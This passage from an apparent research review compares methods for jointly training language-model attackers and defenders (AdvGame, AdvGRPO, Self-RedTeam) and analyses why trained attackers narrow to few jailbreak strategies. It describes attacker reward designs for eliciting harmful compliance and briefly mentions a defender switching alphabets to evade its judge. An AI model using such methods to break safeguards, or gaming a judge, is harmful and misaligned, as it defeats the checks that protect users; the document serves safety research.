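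Two measurements help distinguish a stalled run from a noisy or cycling one. The first is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. This share is close to 100 percent in a stalled run, while a noisy or cycling run can have large gradients in every batch. The second is the attacker's success against a weaker saved version of the defender. If rewards vary again against that version, the current defender was too strong for the attacker.

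### What AdvGame found with GRPO

Researchers disagree about whether GRPO can train a language-model attacker and defender together. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found this joint training unstable with GRPO and built their system, AdvGame, on a different method. Their attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning, and a separate defender model answers the rewritten request. Both models learn at every step.

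For each request, the attacker writes two versions and the defender answers each version twice. A judge model then picks the better of two answers, or the better of two attacks. The training loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, it is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi_\theta(y_l)}\right),$$

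where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. Lowering this loss makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one.

A losing attacker can keep learning from comparisons, because the judge has to pick a winner even when both attacks fail. This helps only if one attack came closer to success than the other. If the judge chooses at random, the loss on average pulls the attacker back toward the reference model, much as a KL penalty would.

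AdvGame also generates its training texts with moving averages of the two models instead of the current versions. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95, which would make the averages lag by about 20 steps. DPO can train on these older samples, whereas the policy gradient formula assumes that samples come from the current policy.

They tested GRPO in the same game, with a judge that scored each answer separately. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rewards fluctuated strongly and were lower overall, especially for the defender. Rewards on held-out prompts were also erratic and declined. This is weak evidence for a vanishing signal, because they do not report how many groups had equal rewards, and their scores ran from −1 to 10, which makes exact ties less likely than with pass-or-fail rewards.

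Their ablations also show that the choice between GRPO and DPO matters less than the combination of training method and sampling. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, that the trained defender answered harmfully. The original model answered 69.6 percent of them harmfully.

| Training method | Samples from current models | Samples from averaged models |
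|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 22.3 | 55.6 |
| DPO | 49.5 | 8.5 |

With samples from the current models, GRPO produced a more robust defender than DPO. Averaging the models helped DPO greatly and hurt GRPO. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The runs aren't perfectly comparable, because DPO used pairwise judgments and GRPO used separate scores. When DPO used separate scores and averaged models, it got 30.8 percent on WildJailbreak. AdvGame also keeps the averaged models as its final product, so removing averaging changes both the training samples and the model being tested.

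Training the attacker mattered less than either of these choices. When the attacker learned only the output format and not how to attack, the defender still reached 16.6 percent. Paulus and colleagues give a single figure for each variant, with no spread across random seeds, so small differences may be due to chance.

On Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO failed in a different way. Its defender was the safest, giving harmful answers to only 1.5 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts, but it answered only 45.6 percent of the harmless requests that resembled attacks. The original model answered 98.8 percent of those requests, and the DPO version answered 69.9 percent. Paulus and colleagues write that better rewards and more tuning might make GRPO work.

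### GRPO with a pretrained attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues later reported stable joint training with GRPO. Their recipe, AdvGRPO, includes several measures to keep the learning signal from disappearing. One is to train the attacker alone first, so that some of its attacks already succeed when the defender starts to learn and the defender also receives a signal.

The attack reward is graded. A judge rates the defender's answer from 0 to 10 for relevance to the harmful request, harm and detail, and the reward is

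$$\frac{\text{relevance}\times(\text{harm}+\text{detail})}{200}.$$

An answer with ratings of 6, 1 and 3 earns the attacker 0.12, so the attacker gets some reward for partial success. It also receives a second reward, with half the weight, for prompts that are coherent and faithful to the objective. The defender's reward is one minus the attack reward on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones.

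AdvGRPO normalizes each kind of reward separately within a group before adding them. Suppose the attack reward has twice the weight of the prompt reward, their standard deviations within a group are 0.02 and 0.2 before weighting, and they are uncorrelated. If we add the weighted rewards before normalizing, the attack reward accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in the total, so the attacker mostly learns to write well-formed prompts. If we normalize each reward first, the attack reward accounts for 80 percent. As in ordinary GRPO, though, normalization can magnify judge errors, and it provides no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are equal.

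Bullwinkel and colleagues removed these components one at a time and trained each variant for 300 steps with three seeds. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded against the defender, with standard deviations across seeds. DAN is a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
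| Full recipe | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Without separate normalization | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Switching every step instead of every 10 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| Without the pretrained attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

The full recipe has the best average on all three tests, but three seeds are too few to establish much. On WildJailbreak, removing the pretrained attacker or the separate normalization raised the average by about one standard error. The wider spread between seeds is more suggestive, but even if the pretrained attacker made no difference to the spread, a ratio as large as 16.9 to 5.4 would occur about 9 percent of the time, assuming normally distributed results. The longer turns made almost no difference on WildJailbreak.

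Separate normalization probably helps the defender indirectly, by producing a better attacker to train against. It changes little within the defender's own groups, because each contains only harmful or only harmless requests and therefore only one kind of reward.

A stronger attacker also seems to help. In the main experiments, a defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker gave harmful answers to 21.2 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 31.7 percent for a defender trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker. But each figure comes from a single run, and the difference is within the spread between seeds in the ablation.

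### Comparing the two defenders

Both groups trained Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, and Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's results from its paper for comparison. But the two papers report different scores for the untrained model, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Model | Scores reported by | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 |
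| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| Untrained | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

AdvGame cut attack success relative to its starting point by 88 percent on WildJailbreak and 72 percent on DAN. AdvGRPO cut it by 75 and 39 percent, even though its attacker was larger. AdvGame's lead is therefore probably real, but its cause is unclear. AdvGame may have done better on WildJailbreak because it took its harmful training requests from that dataset, while AdvGRPO used another. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the defender was weak on DAN because their attacker used a narrow range of attacks.

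AdvGRPO's apparent advantage on harmless requests also mostly disappears when each defender is compared with the untrained model in the same paper. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, AdvGRPO's defender answered 93.6 percent and AdvGame's answered 81.2 percent. But the untrained model scored 95.6 percent in the AdvGRPO paper and 82.4 percent in the AdvGame paper, so training lowered the score by only 2.0 and 1.2 points, respectively.

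The two papers also use different standards for stability. Paulus and colleagues judged stability by whether the players' rewards fluctuated and declined. Bullwinkel and colleagues call all their variants stable because the defender remained helpful on harmless requests throughout training, although rewards also fluctuated in their main co-training run.

Paulus and colleagues' GRPO run on Qwen would probably have met the helpfulness standard, since its defender still answered 93.6 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. The Llama run would have failed it. The supposedly unstable Qwen run ended with almost the same WildJailbreak score as AdvGRPO's full recipe (22.3 versus 21.8 percent), although it did worse on HarmBench.

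So the papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Joint training with GRPO can produce a safer and still helpful defender even while the rewards fluctuate. Neither paper explains the fluctuations, and removing AdvGRPO's components one at a time did not make its defender unhelpful. A direct test would be to run both recipes with the same judge, data and seeds, and record the share of groups in which all rewards are equal.

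### Does a zero-sum reward pay for gibberish?

Paulus and colleagues also object to zero-sum rewards. Their defender earns a high score for answering a harmless request helpfully or steering a harmful one toward something safe. An attacker rewarded with the negative of that score could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which does neither. They expect such an attacker to take this easy route and leave the defender weak against real attacks.

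They therefore swap the objectives, rewarding the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish earns no reward in either case.

The main zero-sum system is Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced. It scores answers differently. One part of the reward depends on whether the answer is harmful, and the other on whether the defender refused when it should have. If each part is worth one point and the classifier labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, the attacker's rewards on a harmful request compare as follows:

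| Defender's answer | AdvGame's score, negated | AdvGame's swapped objective | Self-RedTeam | AdvGRPO's attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | High | High | +2 | Up to 1 |
| Gibberish | High | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Safe refusal or deflection | Low | Low | −2 | About 0 |

Gibberish from the defender earns the attacker as much as a real success only when the attacker receives the negative of AdvGame's own score. In Self-RedTeam, it earns the attacker half as much as moving the defender from refusal to compliance. On a harmless request it earns the attacker nothing extra, because the classifier labels the answer as neither harmful nor a refusal. In AdvGRPO, the attacker's and defender's rewards are opposed on harmful requests, but gibberish earns the defender a full point. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a rule that gives the defender zero if it switches to another alphabet to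 evade the judge.

The objection therefore applies to particular scores, not to zero-sum games in general. Paulus and colleagues also didn't include negated rewards in their ablations. Their GRPO version resembles Self-RedTeam but has swapped objectives and separate models. On Qwen, it lowered WildJailbreak attack success to 22.3 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for Self-RedTeam. The judge also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

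Swapping objectives also doesn't prevent the attacker from losing its learning signal, because once the defender handles every request correctly, all attacks earn the same low reward under either scheme.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues use one language model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a single model this way. Liu and colleagues update their model with REINFORCE++, a critic-free relative of PPO, and normalize advantages separately for each role, a step they describe as critical.

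A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the defender wins 95 percent of the time, and each player gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If we normalize rewards across both roles together, the mean is zero, so every failed attack has an advantage of −1 and every successful one +1. If we normalize each role separately, a failed attack has an advantage of −0.23 and a successful one +4.36. Each rare success then has much more weight than a failure, and the many failures no longer produce large updates that mostly cancel.

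This method also compares each attack with others across the whole batch, so an objective on which attacks always fail keeps the gradient it would lose in GRPO. But if every attack in the batch failed, normalization would enlarge the remaining differences, such as those from the KL penalty or the formatting reward, and the attacker would train on those instead.

Liu and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium of their idealized game, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, worth −1 to the defender, the attacker could send that prompt every time and limit the defender's payoff to −1. The defender could do better by always refusing, which earns zero, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

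La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that a defender that refuses everything can also satisfy the theorem. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer earns more than a refusal, neither player can gain by changing strategy. All attacks then earn zero, so the attacker gets no gradient even though the game is formally at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues guard against this by making half the requests harmless and penalizing the defender for refusing them.

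Their experiments support training against an opponent that learns. On WildJailbreak, 74.2 percent of attacks succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-14B. Training on a fixed set of attacks lowered this to 51.4 percent, and self-play lowered it to 27.2 percent. Self-play alone also lowered the model's win rate on a standard test of ordinary conversation from 36.9 to 21.0 percent. Adding ordinary supervised training restored the win rate to 38.1 percent but raised attack success to 37.2 percent.

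Self-play also produced more varied attacks than training against a frozen defender. With the frozen defender, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30 percent in self-play. These comparisons support joint training but don't show that sharing parameters helps, because none of the variants had two separate models.

Sharing parameters could weaken both roles, as La Malfa and colleagues argue. Let $g_A$ be the gradient that improves the attacks and $g_D$ the one that improves the answers. A shared model moves by $\eta(g_A+g_D)$. For small steps in a zero-sum game, the attacker's gain against an unchanged defender, the defender's gain against an unchanged attacker, and the change in the defender's reward when the two updated roles meet are

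$$\eta\big(\|g_A\|^2+g_A\!\cdot g_D\big),\qquad \eta\big(\|g_D\|^2+g_A\!\cdot g_D\big),\qquad \eta\big(\|g_D\|^2-\|g_A\|^2\big).$$

If the two gradients conflict, $g_A\cdot g_D$ is negative and both roles improve less. This term cancels when the roles play each other, so the problem doesn't show up in the self-play reward curve, and detecting it requires an outside opponent.

La Malfa and colleagues ran such a test. They kept Self-RedTeam's objective but froze the base model and trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each role. They then tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests against the same untrained model. At 3 billion parameters, the separate attacker succeeded 35 percent of the time and Self-RedTeam's attacker 18 percent. At 7 billion, the rates were 24 and 9 percent. These gaps are larger than sampling error would explain, but weight sharing may not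 be the only cause, because Self-RedTeam trains the full model instead of adapters.

The defender benefited less consistently. On WildJailbreak, the separate design lowered attack success from 88.5 to 72.1 percent at 3 billion parameters but raised it from 72.6 to 75.6 percent at 7 billion and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent at 14 billion. Some adapter runs also collapsed into nonsense, such as long rows of exclamation marks.

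Self-RedTeam may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. La Malfa and colleagues measured a 72.6 percent attack success rate against its 7-billion-parameter defender, while Liu and colleagues reported 48.9 percent and Paulus and colleagues 41.1 percent. Scores for the untrained model also differ, but not by enough to explain the gap between La Malfa and colleagues' figure and Liu and colleagues'.

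La Malfa and colleagues matched each design's attackers against the other design's defenders. The separate attackers succeeded 17 and 18 percent of the time at the two smaller sizes, and Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6 percent of the time. In Liu and colleagues' own training runs, Self-RedTeam's defender had given harmless answers nearly 100 percent of the time. Players at equilibrium could produce that result, but then no attacker should beat the shared defenders, even one from another training run. Unless the different judges explain the gap, Self-RedTeam's attacker had stopped finding weaknesses that still existed.

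## Why maximizing reward narrows a generator

A generator that repeats a handful of attacks can win most of its games and still reveal few of the opponent's weaknesses. Expected reward doesn't include a bonus for variety, so a generator can maximize it with a single attack. The usual policy gradient updates also favour whichever successful attack is already more common, even if another works equally well.

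### Three kinds of collapse

Entropy collapse is a loss of randomness in the policy's individual choices. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measure this randomness as the average token entropy,

$$H=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the next token and $y_{<t}$ the text before it. $H$ is zero when the model is certain of every token. Mode collapse is the usual name for narrowing to a few kinds of output when others would also earn reward. In strategy-level collapse, a form of mode collapse, the wording still varies but the underlying kind of attack does not.

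Suppose a generator has eight strategies and four ways to word each one, all equally likely. Its output then has 5 bits of entropy, 3 from the choice of strategy and 2 from the wording. Other generators divide their entropy differently:

| Generator | Strategy entropy | Wording entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 strategies, 4 wordings each | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 strategies, 1 wording each | 3 | 0 | 3 |
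| 1 strategy, 32 wordings | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The second generator has lost entropy but no strategies. The third has lost seven of its eight strategies but has the same total entropy as the first.

In long texts, the choice of strategy accounts for only a small part of the entropy. *What Broke & Why* reports a search agent whose token entropy started at 0.188. At that level, a 300-token attack has a total entropy of about 56 nats, and a choice among eight equally likely strategies contributes at most 2.1 of them. Losing seven of those strategies while keeping the wording as varied as before would lower the token entropy only to 0.181. The agent's entropy fell to 0.070 within 250 steps, which is a clear loss of randomness, but the entropy curve doesn't show how many strategies it lost.

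*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) describes mode collapse without entropy collapse in flow-based generators, which turn random noise into an output in many small steps. A preset noise schedule keeps the policy's entropy fixed, but training still concentrated the outputs on one kind of high-reward output.

Mode collapse in an attacker also differs from mode collapse in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to imitate real data. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes a collapsed GAN as covering only a few parts of the data distribution. The GAN's objective penalizes this. If the data are half sports reports and half weather reports and the generator writes only sports reports, an ideal discriminator gives a sports report a 1/3 probability of being real and a weather report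 a probability of 1. The generator would therefore earn three times as much reward for a weather report, although it may never produce one. An attacker has no data to match, and an attack that always works earns the same reward however often the attacker uses it.

### Why expected reward does not pay for variety

Against a fixed defender, the attacker in matching pennies gains nothing by randomizing. The same holds for any fixed objective and opponent, and the argument has three steps:

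1. Each attack $x$ has a fixed expected reward $r(x)$, because neither the opponent nor the judge changes.
2. The generator's expected reward is $J=\sum_x\pi(x)\,r(x)$, an average of these rewards weighted by the generator's own probabilities. It is linear in those probabilities.
3. A weighted average can't exceed its largest value. A generator that always sends one best attack therefore earns at least as much as any mixture.

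If one attack succeeds 60 percent of the time and every other attack 59 percent or less, the only optimal policy sends the first attack every time. If several attacks tie for best, any division of probability among them is optimal. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states this for rewards of 0 and 1, where any policy that produces only successful outputs is optimal, whether it uses one of them or all of them.

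The argument applies to each objective separately, so an attacker with 96 objectives could still use 96 different attacks. It also covers only the best policy, which training may never reach. When several attacks tie for the highest reward, a generator that uses one of them earns the same reward as a generator that uses them all, so any narrowing among them has to come from the way the generator learns.

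### Narrowing among equally good attacks

Language models choose tokens with a softmax, which turns numbers called logits into probabilities. If we treat whole attacks as the options and give each its own logit $\theta_i$, attack $i$ has probability $p_i=e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. An exact policy gradient then moves the logits at the rates

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-J).$$

Suppose attack A has probability 0.2, attack B 0.1 and attack C 0.7. A and B always work and C never does, so the average reward is 0.3. The logits of A, B and C start to move at rates of 0.14, 0.07 and −0.21. Although A and B have the same advantage, A's logit rises twice as fast because A is twice as common.

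The difference keeps growing. For both working attacks,

$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{-\theta_i}=-e^{-\theta_i}p_i(1-J)=-\frac{1-J}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}},$$

so $e^{-\theta_A}-e^{-\theta_B}$ never changes. As C disappears, $\theta_A$ grows without limit and $e^{-\theta_A}$ goes to zero. $e^{-\theta_B}$ then approaches a positive constant, which means that $\theta_B$ stops rising. In the limit, A has all the probability.

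This conserved difference also lets us calculate the whole path:

| Success rate | Share of A | Share of B | Odds of A to B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 44% | 16% | 2.75 | 1.02 |
| 93% | 80% | 13% | 6 | 0.63 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2% | 51 | 0.10 |

Entropy rises at first because the generator produces the failing attack C, initially its most common choice, less often. The odds between the two working attacks become more unequal throughout training. B's probability also rises early and falls later, so someone who took a measurement partway through training could conclude that the generator was becoming more varied.

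Once C has almost disappeared, the advantages of A and B approach zero, so the odds grow only with the square root of training time. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the odds grow in proportion to time instead. This division multiplies all three rates by the same factor, so the generator follows the same path faster.

Sinha and colleagues derive the general equation for two attacks $i$ and $j$ with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$:

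$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

They conclude that the odds grow exponentially and that collapse is inevitable with any optimization algorithm. The equation is correct, but the odds would grow exponentially only if its right-hand side stayed above some positive number, and it shrinks toward zero.

Natural policy gradient is a counterexample to the claim about algorithms. It measures step size by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters. As Cui and colleagues explain, each logit then moves in proportion to its advantage, without the factor $p_i$. In the example, the rates become 0.7, 0.7 and −0.3. A stays exactly twice as common as B, and they end at 2/3 and 1/3. The objective is the same in both cases, so the plain gradient's extra narrowing comes from the factor $p_i$. In a real network, all outputs share parameters, so neither calculation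 holds exactly.

### How sampling noise picks a winner

With exact gradients, two working attacks that start equally common stay equally common, but sampling breaks the tie. If the working attacks A and B each have probability 0.15 and C has 0.7, about 82 percent of groups of 16 contain unequal numbers of A and B. The update favours whichever of the two is more frequent, which makes it more likely to be ahead in the next group too.

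Lochab and colleagues observed this in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where they could track every probability. Even from a uniform start, GRPO amplified whichever correct output happened to be ahead and collapsed to an arbitrary one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) similarly proves that, given several equally good options and one bad one, both REINFORCE and GRPO end on a single good option if there is no KL penalty.

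Sinha and colleagues trained a policy to move through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. The policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus.

A rare attack can disappear because the generator stops sampling it. An attack with probability 0.001 appears in 1.6 percent of groups of 16. Lochab and colleagues argue that when outputs are sampled in groups of $K$, an attack much rarer than one in $K$ gets almost no signal and can't recover. This is too pessimistic if the same attack works for many objectives. With 96 objectives and 16 attacks sampled for each, an attack with probability 0.001 for every objective appears at least once in 79 percent of batches.

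Natural policy gradient removes the systematic drift toward the more common attack, but its sampled updates still randomly shift the odds between equally good attacks.

### When entropy falls and when it rises

Cui and colleagues derived a rule for how one small update with learning rate $\eta$ changes entropy. For a plain policy gradient with a separate logit for each action,

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big),$$

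where $A(a)$ is the advantage of action $a$. Entropy falls when the likely actions are also the good ones, and a rare action with a high advantage raises it. In the example with A, B and C, the covariance starts at about −0.10 because the likeliest attack fails. Entropy therefore rises until the working attacks are common enough to change the sign.

The same rule helps explain why GRPO tends to lower token entropy. *STARE* (2026) points out that most sampled tokens already had high probability. Because all tokens in an output share one advantage, reinforcing a successful output mostly makes likely tokens likelier, and this outweighs the effect of the few unlikely tokens.

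Training on failures can counteract this narrowing. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training only on tokens with nonnegative advantages caused the most severe entropy collapse, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages kept entropy high. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) shows that if sampled outputs have similar gradients and most are failures, an update can lower the probability of every sampled output, including the successes, and shift that probability to outputs the model did not sample.

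An attacker that starts with few successes may therefore become more varied before it narrows. The attackers in Tava's earlier co-training runs did this, but we can't be sure that failures were the cause, because the measure used in those runs was the distance between attacks rather than entropy.

Cui and colleagues tracked entropy in 11 models trained on mathematics and programming problems without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. In a separate GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely followed the measured drop in entropy, as the rule predicts.

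They also fitted accuracy $R$ to entropy $H$ using the curve $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, with constants $a$ and $b$ for each model and dataset. On this curve, accuracy can't exceed $b-a$, which it reaches when entropy is zero. They caution that the curve isn't a general law, because other studies found different patterns with other models or training data. Entropy and accuracy also changed together over time, so the fit doesn't show that losing entropy caused accuracy to plateau.

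### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty is supposed to prevent collapse. With penalty weight $\beta$ and reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the objective becomes

$$\sum_x\pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

It is no longer linear in the probabilities. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one attack to another gains nothing, so $r(x)-\beta\log\big(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$ has the same value for every attack. Solving for $\pi$ gives

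$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad \frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(x')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x')}\,e^{(r(x)-r(x'))/\beta}.$$

The odds are extremely sensitive to reward when $\beta$ is small. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained an attacker with $\beta=0.005$ and a reward of 1 for success. At that setting, if one attack succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, the 0.10 gap multiplies the odds of generating the first rather than the second by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Two attacks that are equally likely under the reference model stay within a factor of ten of each other only if their success rates differ by less than 1.2 percentage points.

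*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. With $\beta=0.001$, which the paper describes as a common value, the same gap multiplies the odds by $2.6\times10^{43}$.

When two attacks have equal rewards, their relative odds at the optimum match those under the reference model for any $\beta$. The penalty can therefore preserve variety the reference model already has, but it doesn't make rare attacks more common relative to equally successful ones. At $\beta=0.005$, an attack that is 1,000 times rarer than another under the reference model needs a success rate 3.5 percentage points higher to become equally common.

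The factor of $e^{20}$ describes an ideal optimum. Training usually stops long before reaching it, and a network can't set each attack's probability independently. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the optimum even narrower. At an overall success rate of 40 percent, this division has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by about two, which raises the factor to about $e^{41}$.

GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's usual KL estimate may penalize the forward KL divergence instead of the one in the formula. The forward KL averages the log-ratio over the reference model's outputs rather than the generator's. The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)/(\Lambda-r(x))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the two attacks with success rates of 60 and 50 percent are the only options and equally likely under the reference model, this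 optimum favours the better one by about 40 to 1 at $\beta=0.005$, ignoring the division by the standard deviation. This is still narrow, but far less so than 485 million to 1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the first formula that the generator can't collapse, because the optimum gives every attack some probability if the reference model does. But that probability can be too small to matter. In the $e^{20}$ example, the less successful attack would appear about once in 485 million samples.

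A generator can also become much narrower during training than it is at the optimum. With exact gradients and $\beta=0.005$, the odds between A and B in the earlier example rise far above 2 to 1, then slowly fall back to it. The return is slow because, once the odds reach about 50 to 1, the gradient reducing them is roughly a hundred times weaker than the one that first separated the two attacks. A run that stops early would therefore end with a narrow generator, even though the optimum keeps both attacks.

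### Tests on language models

To test what happens when rewards are equal, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several seeds and penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two answers. In most of those runs the answer was 1, which the model already wrote more often before training.

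The KL-regularized optimum would have kept the two answers in their original ratio, so it can't explain the collapse if the untrained model produced both regularly. The feedback between sampling and updating can explain it, and the starting preference for 1 would explain why most runs ended there.

Larger tasks show a related pattern. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning often raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. A model that repeats the same solution gains little from extra attempts. They attribute this to the choice of KL divergence, especially the usual reverse KL, which averages over the generator's own outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the KL penalty's strength and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities matter more, since forward and reverse KL can each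 give a narrow or a varied optimum.

Lochab and colleagues tested whether more entropy means more varied solutions. For each correct solution to a mathematics problem, they measured the share of its equations that did not appear in the model's other correct solutions. Averaged over four sets of problems, the share was 0.182 with GRPO and 0.154 when they added an entropy term to the objective. But the same term slightly improved another measure of variety, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeded, by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points in three models.

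Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning can also narrow a generator. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The longer they trained it, the less its solutions varied in answer, sequence of operations and meaning. Some of the narrowness in a model after reinforcement learning may therefore come from earlier training, so researchers have to compare it with the model just before reinforcement learning began.

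Most of these experiments used mathematics problems with a fixed checker. This resembles training an attacker against a frozen defender, although a defender's replies and a judge's scores are noisier. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) say in *Stable-GFlowNet* that maximizing expected reward leads a model to produce a single high-reward attack most of the time. They instead train the generator to sample attacks in proportion to their rewards. If the reward is the success rate, the generator would produce an attack that succeeds 60 percent of the time six times for every five times it produces one that succeeds 50 percent of the time.

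### Would an adapting opponent keep the attacker varied?

The main objection to the linearity argument is that the defender also learns. If the attacker always uses A, the defender should learn to block A, which lowers A's reward. The reward of an attack then depends on how often the attacker has used it, so the first step of the argument fails.

The objection is correct if the defender adapts immediately but can block only a few attacks at a time. Suppose ten attacks work and the defender can block any three after seeing the attacker's probabilities. An attacker that uses all ten equally keeps 70 percent of its successes, while one that relies on a single attack keeps none. Lochab and colleagues proved more generally that if an adversary can remove a limited number of the successful outputs, spreading probability evenly over all of them gives the best worst-case result.

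A slower defender gives the attacker time to narrow before it responds. Suppose the attacker has only A and B left when the defender learns to block A completely while B still always works. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, the number of steps until the attacker uses B half the time depends on how common B still is:

| Share of B when the defender blocks A | Steps until B reaches 50% |
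|---|---|
| 10% | 66 |
| 1% | about 540 |
| 0.1% | about 5,060 |

The attacker switches quickly if the defender responds early, but if the defender responds late, the attacker fails almost every time for thousands of steps. When attacks are sampled, most groups of 16 in that period contain no B. The objection therefore depends on the defender learning quickly compared with how fast the attacker loses its alternatives.

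Even if the defender adapts quickly, the attacker may just switch from one narrow type of attack to the next when each fix blocks only one attack, as the players switch sides in matching pennies. A defender that learns to refuse every harmful request blocks B along with A, so switching brings the attacker no reward.

The evidence on whether a learning defender prevents this narrowing is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's tactics stayed far more varied in self-play than against a frozen defender. Tava updated the defender once for every two attacker updates, and this delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. Tava ran each condition only once, and neither study varied the defender's learning speed while holding everything else fixed.

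## Experiments that trace narrowing in trained attackers

Tava's two studies tracked a language-model attacker through training to find out when and why its attacks narrow. They followed up on a report by Bullwinkel and colleagues that AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a few framings, and that a method for stabilizing token entropy did not change its dominant strategy. The first study reproduced the narrowing in three runs. The second changed one setting at a time and recorded enough detail to compare six possible causes.

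### The set-up and the measure

In both studies, the attacker is a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained with GRPO, and the defender is Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Before each update, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. A classifier judges the defender's answers, and the attacker is rewarded only for success. Its instructions contain no example strategies, so it has to find its own.

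After every two attacker updates, the defender trains with DPO on preference pairs. In pairs made from successful attacks, the preferred response is a short refusal rather than the harmful answer. In pairs made from harmless requests, the preferred response is an answer rather than a refusal. Each defender update takes only about 12 optimizer steps.

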